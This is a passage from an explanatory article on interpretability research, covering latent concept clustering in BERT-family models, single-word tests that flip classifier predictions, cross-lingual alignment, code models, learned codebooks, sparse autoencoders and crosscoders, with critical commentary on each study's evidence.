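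Negative concepts dominated the last two layers of BERT, while positive concepts were more common in ALBERT. To see whether this difference reflected a bias in the models' predictions, Durrani and colleagues ran all three sentiment models on 37,000 random sentences. BERT labelled 69.5% of them negative, XLM-R 67.4% and ALBERT 64.4%. This order weakly supports a link, but ALBERT still labelled most sentences negative despite having more positive concepts. The researchers found no clear evidence of a link, and three models are too few to establish one.

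### Using the clusters to change predictions

Durrani and colleagues also tested whether words from polarity concepts can change a model's answer. They took sentences that the model had labelled negative, put one word from a positive concept in front of each, and counted how often the prediction became positive. They repeated this for every word in the concept and did the same in the other direction. The flipping accuracy of a concept is:

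flipping accuracy = number of changed predictions / (words in the concept × sentences tested)

For example, a concept of 20 words and a set of 100 sentences give 2,000 trials. If the prediction changes in 860 of them, the flipping accuracy is 43%.

The researchers used a small held-out set to find the five concepts per class that changed predictions most often, then measured their effect using the test set. The table gives the range across the last three layers.

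| Model | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Non-toxic to toxic | Toxic to non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41–44% | 41–45% | 42–65% | 7–11% |
| XLM-R | 42–43% | 30–34% | 39–69% | 7–10% |
| ALBERT | 69–77% | 70–74% | 65–91.5% | 0% |

Dalvi and his colleagues conclude that the models are fragile and rely heavily on individual words, ALBERT most of all. The test shows that adding one word often changes the prediction, which is stronger evidence than the clusters alone. But the figures are for the most effective concepts, so a typical polarity concept would probably change fewer predictions.

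It is also unclear how many of the changed predictions are errors. Some toxic concepts consist of slurs, and putting a slur in front of a harmless sentence can make the result toxic, in which case the model is right to change its answer. Adding a harmless word to a hateful sentence does not make it acceptable, so a good classifier should produce the low figures in the last column. The sentiment results are harder to explain this way, but even there a strongly negative word at the start of a mildly positive sentence could reasonably change a reader's judgement.

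Durrani and colleagues report no comparison with random words, or with obviously emotive words chosen without clustering. Testing random words would show how often any out-of-place word at the start of the input changes the prediction. This is especially important for the ALBERT hate speech model, which switched to "toxic" in up to 91.5% of trials and never switched the other way. That could happen if almost any unexpected word made it predict "toxic". Testing emotive words from a sentiment dictionary would show whether clustering finds triggers that a person would not have thought of.

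### The same method across languages

A later paper that Dalvi co-wrote, *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces* (Mousi, Durrani and colleagues, 2024), used clusters to test whether fine-tuning brings languages closer together inside a model. The researchers examined mBERT, XLM-R and the translation-capable model mT5, using K-means to make 600 clusters per layer for each language. They counted an English cluster as matching a German one if at least 80% of its distinct words had a translation in the German cluster, according to a dictionary that lists up to ten translations per word. To prevent a small cluster from matching a huge one, they also required that the sizes differ by no more than 40%.

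German and English clusters matched more often in higher layers, where clusters were based more on meaning and less on spelling. For example, layer 12 had a cluster of colour words in each language, while lower layers had clusters of English words ending in "-ly" and German words ending in "-lich". Fine-tuning increased the matches further, mainly in the higher layers. In an mBERT model trained to recognise names of people, places and organisations, matches reached 42%, then dipped in the last layer.

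The increase extended to languages absent from the fine-tuning data. After Mousi and colleagues trained mT5 to translate between French and English, its German and Spanish clusters also matched English ones more often. The model could partly translate from German, scoring 19 to 28 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. A model trained on German–English translation scored 36 to 40, and base mT5 scored close to zero. Similarly, mBERT trained on English and German names reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 77.9 in French and 68.0 in Spanish.

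The researchers suggest that this closer alignment helps the models handle new languages, but they caution that their results are only correlations. The comparison with the base models is particularly weak evidence because those models had never learned to translate or label names. Fine-tuning would raise their scores from near zero even if the alignment between languages had no effect.

The second measure was the share of clusters that mix languages, with each language contributing at least 30% of the words. After mT5 was trained to translate, this share fell below 5% in the final layers of its decoder, the part that writes the translation. Keeping languages apart is useful there because the decoder has to produce words in one particular language. In mBERT trained on names, mixed clusters remained common, which Mousi and colleagues attribute to clusters for the output classes. If the task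 is to label places, the model can group German and English place names without matching each name to its translation. The polarity concepts in the sentiment models are similar, because their words are also grouped by a shared label.

### Models of program code

Sharma and colleagues also compared how three kinds of fine-tuning changed the last layer of CodeBERT, a version of BERT for program code. One task was to label each symbol with its syntactic role, much like part-of-speech tagging. The others were to detect code that would fail to compile and to identify the programming language. Before fine-tuning, the score for alignment with syntax was 0.719 at a 90% threshold. It rose to 0.869 in the model trained on syntax, but fell to 0.611 in the one trained on compile errors and to 0.485 in the one trained to identify the language.

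These scores do not mean that fewer than half of the clusters in the language classifier match a syntactic category. As in the speech study, the score averages the share of matching clusters with the share of matched categories. The two shares moved by very different amounts:

| CodeBERT version | Clusters that match a category | Categories matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 93.7% | 50.0% | 0.719 |
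| Trained on syntax | 97.4% | 76.4% | 0.869 |
| Trained on compile errors | 87.4% | 34.7% | 0.611 |
| Trained on language classification | 84.3% | 12.7% | 0.485 |

Most of the fall after fine-tuning on language classification comes from the categories, and part of that is due to a change in the test. For this task, Sharma and colleagues used categories from six programming languages, which more than doubled the list. The number of categories the clusters matched fell from 36 to 21, but the share matched fell much more steeply because the list was longer.

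Classification tasks do not always push syntax out of the upper layers. In a second model, UniXCoder, the base version scored only 0.172 in the last layer. Training on syntax raised the score to 0.823, training on compile errors raised it to 0.493, and training on language classification raised it to 0.398. The number of clusters that matched a category rose from 96 of 350 to at least 227 in every case. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on how the base model's last layer was organised as well as on the new task, since CodeBERT started with many syntactic clusters and UniXCoder with few.

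## Do the clusters show what the model uses, and does the method work on larger models?

All the match rates in the two 2022 studies depend on K, the number of clusters per layer. The researchers set K by hand after two standard methods failed to give a usable value. The elbow method plots the spread within clusters against K to find a bend, after which adding clusters reduces the spread much less, but Sajjad and colleagues found no bend. The silhouette method measures how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one, and its score was highest at just ten clusters. The researchers then tried values from 200 to 1,600 and settled on 1,000 as a compromise.

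Too many clusters would have inflated the results, because tiny clusters, like the one with only "good" and "great", easily match a category by chance. If 40% of all words are nouns, a random pair of words would match "noun" 16% of the time, while twenty random words would include the 18 nouns required for a match only about five times in a million.

Durrani and colleagues ran their BERT experiments at five values of K from 200 to 1,000, and the trends held. But these checks are not independent, because the algorithm builds a single tree of mergers and K only decides where it stops. Going from 1,000 clusters to 600 on the same data takes 400 more mergers, which leaves at least 200 clusters unchanged. The checks show that the trends hold when the same tree is cut into fewer clusters, but they cannot show that a different algorithm would find the same groups or that a layer holds any particular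 number of concepts.

### What a probe finds and clustering misses

The silhouette method also selects very few clusters in newer models. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) studied seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models to identify the emotion in 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They then used K-means to cluster the representations at the end of the prompts, one per comment. The silhouette score was highest at two clusters in every model, and these clusters largely separated positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy of 78–84%.

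When K was set to 28, the number of labels, the best agreement between clusters and labels was only 0.171 to 0.213, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Linear probes trained on the same representations recovered the labels much better, with an F1 score, averaged over the 28 labels, of 0.360 to 0.404. A probe that always predicted "neutral" would score about 0.02. The probes even did better than the models' own answers. When given the list of labels, the six larger models scored 0.208 to 0.289.

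Comments with different emotion labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster about twice as often as comments from different families. This pattern was weaker with agglomerative clustering than with K-means. In the smallest Llama model, averaging the representations of a comment's words, instead of using the one at the final position, cut the agreement from 0.171 to 0.045.

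A low match rate is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information, as was the case with grammar in the earlier studies. Iyer and colleagues also point out that neither clustering nor probing shows which distinctions a model uses to produce its answer.

### Connecting clusters to predictions

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, used clusters to explain individual predictions. Their method, Latent Concept Attribution, has four steps:

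1. Cluster the representations from the task's training data. For tasks that label whole sentences, include the special marker whose representation the final classifier reads.
2. For a new sentence, estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction, and keep the top words that together account for half of the total.
3. Use a trained classifier to assign the representation of each of these words to one of the clusters.
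4. Show the cluster as the explanation, with a summary by ChatGPT of what it has in common with the sentence.

An ordinary explanation might only highlight the word "trump", but the cluster can show whether the model represents it as a verb, a family name or part of a building's name.

Four annotators judged explanations of 50 predictions. They found the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful in 44, but ChatGPT's summary helped in only 17. The third step also introduces errors. For BERT's last layer on the sentiment task, the classifier chose the right cluster for 68% of held-out representations and had it among its top five choices for 94%.

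An explanation can help a reader without describing what the model did, so the researchers also tested the effect of removing a concept. They averaged the representations in the most relevant cluster, subtracted this average from the marker's representation in the last layer, and ran RoBERTa's prediction again. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removal | Predictions changed | Changed by random vectors |
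|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.13% |
| MNLI | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.55% |

The gap is large, but the control is weak. A random vector in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given representation, so subtracting it changes little that matters. The average of a cluster probably resembles the representation it is subtracted from, so subtracting it may remove much more than one concept. This is especially likely in the last layer, where the researchers note that representations are crowded together. Accuracy on the two-class tasks fell close to guessing, which is consistent with the classifier having lost most of its input.

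Later studies remove only the part of the representation that points in the concept's direction. If h is the representation and v is the concept vector, the result is:

h − (h·v / |v|²) × v

h·v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |v|² is the squared length of v. If h = (3, 4) and v = (2, 0), then h·v is 6 and |v|² is 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). The formula removes everything in the direction of v, whatever the length of v.

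In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined this projection with a better control. Their method learns a set of concept vectors that help predict a higher layer's representations from a lower layer's. For each sentence, they found the most important word, projected its concept out of the sentence's representation, and measured how well a probe could still classify the sentence. In eight of nine settings, removing the word's own concept hurt classification more than removing another concept from the same set.

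In their most striking result, for RoBERTa on film reviews, the probe's accuracy fell from about 88% to 6%. With two classes, reversing all the probe's answers would make 94% of them right, so the removal moved most sentences to the wrong side of the probe's boundary without erasing the information about sentiment. The test shows what a probe relies on, but the model itself may rely on something else.

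In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the model. They projected the concept out of the last-layer representation that determines the prediction and measured how much the model's own confidence changed.

### Memory limits and learned codebooks

Agglomerative clustering needs the distance between every pair of points. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n points, or about 20 billion for 200,000 word occurrences. Storing these distances at eight bytes each takes 160 GB, before any working space, and doubling the number of occurrences quadruples the memory. Sajjad and colleagues reported about 400 GB for 200,000 vectors, and Durrani and colleagues reported the same amount for 250,000.

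Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared clustering algorithms that use fewer computing resources, which let them study larger language models and concepts made of phrases. K-means was a viable replacement, as was the leaders algorithm, which adds a point to an existing cluster if it lies within a fixed distance and otherwise starts a new one. According to the paper on Latent Concept Attribution, both assume round clusters, which limits their use for groups with irregular boundaries.

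K-means also tends to make clusters of similar size. In *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026) grouped recorded English words and compared the groups with the true vocabulary, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. K-means scored 40 out of 100, while an agglomerative method that merged clusters by their average distance scored 67. The 2022 studies used Ward's criterion, which favours compact clusters much as K-means does, so switching from Ward to K-means may lower cluster quality less than this gap suggests.

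Vector Quantized Latent Concepts replaces clustering with a codebook, a learned list of 400 vectors. A small network, the encoder, adjusts each representation slightly and assigns it to the nearest vector in the codebook. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the original representation from that vector alone. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction more accurate, while each codebook vector moves towards the average of the representations assigned to it. If a vector goes unused for long enough, the method moves it to a representation that the codebook fits badly. After training, the words assigned to the same vector form a concept.

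Each word needs only 400 comparisons, however many other words there are, and the method processes the data in small batches. The researchers measured the cost on film reviews, using representations from Qwen2.5-3B:

| Method | Word pieces | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | 100,000 | – | about 3.5 hours |
| Hierarchical clustering | 200,000 | 229 GB | – |
| K-means | 500,000 | 17.5 GB | about 7 minutes |
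| Learned codebook | 500,000 | 2.5 GB | about 9 minutes |

Hierarchical clustering failed beyond 200,000. Its memory figure is for ordinary memory and the other two are for GPU memory, but the difference is too large for that to affect the comparison. The advantage over K-means is less fundamental, because K-means can also run in batches.

Researchers must still choose the codebook's size in advance. On one news task, codebooks of 200, 400 and 800 vectors gave nearly the same confidence changes after removal (0.720, 0.729 and 0.712). Garg and colleagues found that their method effectively used 30 vectors with a codebook of 50, 139 with 400, and 185 with 1,200. Most of a very large codebook therefore goes unused, although this does not identify a correct number of concepts.

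Garg and colleagues also tested whether people could understand the concepts. Fourteen annotators saw only word clouds for 19 film reviews and guessed whether the model had classified each review as positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with the learned concepts and 54% of the time, barely better than chance, with hierarchical clusters.

### Fine-tuned RoBERTa and prompted Llama and Qwen

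The 2026 study by Yu and colleagues ran the same removal test on fine-tuned RoBERTa and on two larger models that received only a prompt describing the task. The table shows the change in confidence when they removed a codebook concept and, in brackets, the share of predictions that changed.

| Task | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Llama-2-7B, prompted | Qwen2.5-3B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.726 (87.5%) | 0.028 (35.4%) | 0.195 (19.6%) |
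| Film review sentiment | 0.493 (45.6%) | 0.060 (36.9%) | 0.090 (8.3%) |
| Toxicity | 0.466 (43.6%) | 0.123 (13.6%) | 0.168 (15.8%) |

The models differ in training as well as size, so the results don't show that concepts matter less in larger models. Fine-tuning had organised RoBERTa's last layer around the task's labels, so one direction could largely determine the decision. Llama and Qwen had no such training, and their last layers have to support predicting any next word. The test also used the representation of the classification marker for RoBERTa, but that of the prompt's final word piece for the other two. Fine-tuning Llama on the same tasks would make the comparison fairer.

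The confidence figures also understate the effect on Llama. On news topics, its confidence changed by only 0.028, yet more than a third of its predictions changed. This can happen when the top answers are nearly tied and a small change reverses their order.

The choice of method mattered more for Llama than for RoBERTa. On RoBERTa, the codebook, K-means and hierarchical clustering gave results within 0.02 of one another on every task. On Llama, K-means had less than half the effect of the codebook on all three tasks.

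Clustering does work on a prompted model. In the tests of Latent Concept Attribution, 67% of the clusters in Llama-2's last layer came almost entirely from one class of film review, compared with 95% in fine-tuned RoBERTa. But Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Most of the strongest models are closed, so outside researchers usually cannot get the internal representations these methods need.

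### Clusters and sparse autoencoders

The clustering assigns each word occurrence to exactly one group. "Walked" in a negative film review might be grouped with past-tense verbs, with words for motion or with words from negative reviews, even if its representation carries all three properties. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of features, each a direction in the latent space, and reconstructs every representation as a sum of a few of them, so one occurrence of "walked" can have a feature for each property.

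Yu and colleagues compared their codebook with existing sparse autoencoders for Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. In the main comparison, they assigned each word piece to its strongest feature, averaged the representations sharing that feature and projected out the average. In an appendix, they ran a test closer to normal use, switching off the five strongest features directly. The table gives the changes in confidence.

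| Model and task | Codebook concept | Strongest feature, averaged | Five features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news topic | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.327 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Gemma, news topic | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, toxicity | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Gemma, film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

The codebook outperforms the averaged features in every row, but that comparison turns the autoencoder into a clustering method and discards its main advantage. When the researchers switched off five features directly, the autoencoder had the larger effect in two of the six cases. The codebook also learned from each task's training data, whereas the autoencoders were ready-made. All the tasks were classification, where one broad concept per text may be enough. The results support codebooks as compact summaries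 for such tasks, but they provide little evidence about which method better describes a model that is writing or reasoning.

### Comparing base and fine-tuned models through shared features

Sparse features also offer a different way to study fine-tuning. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns one dictionary for both, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. The relative lengths of the two directions show where the feature belongs. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) defines the score as:

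R = length in base model / (length in base model + length in fine-tuned model)

A score near 1 means only the base model has the feature, a score near 0 means only the fine-tuned model has it, and a score near 0.5 means both models have it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a base model with its chat version. They found that the usual crosscoder training loss could make a concept look new in the chat model even when the base model already had it. With a different loss, they found features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusing a request. These features affected the model's behaviour. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with two versions of it, one trained on example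 answers and one by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models.

Even so, crosscoders can separate two changes that look the same when we compare clusters. If fine-tuning moves "walked" from a cluster of past-tense verbs to a cluster of words from negative reviews, the old cluster shrinks or disappears whether or not the model still represents tense. A crosscoder could show a past-tense feature that the original and fine-tuned models share, alongside a new feature for negative reviews. Applying one to BERT before and after sentiment training could directly test whether the grammatical information that probes still recover belongs to features that survived fine-tuning.
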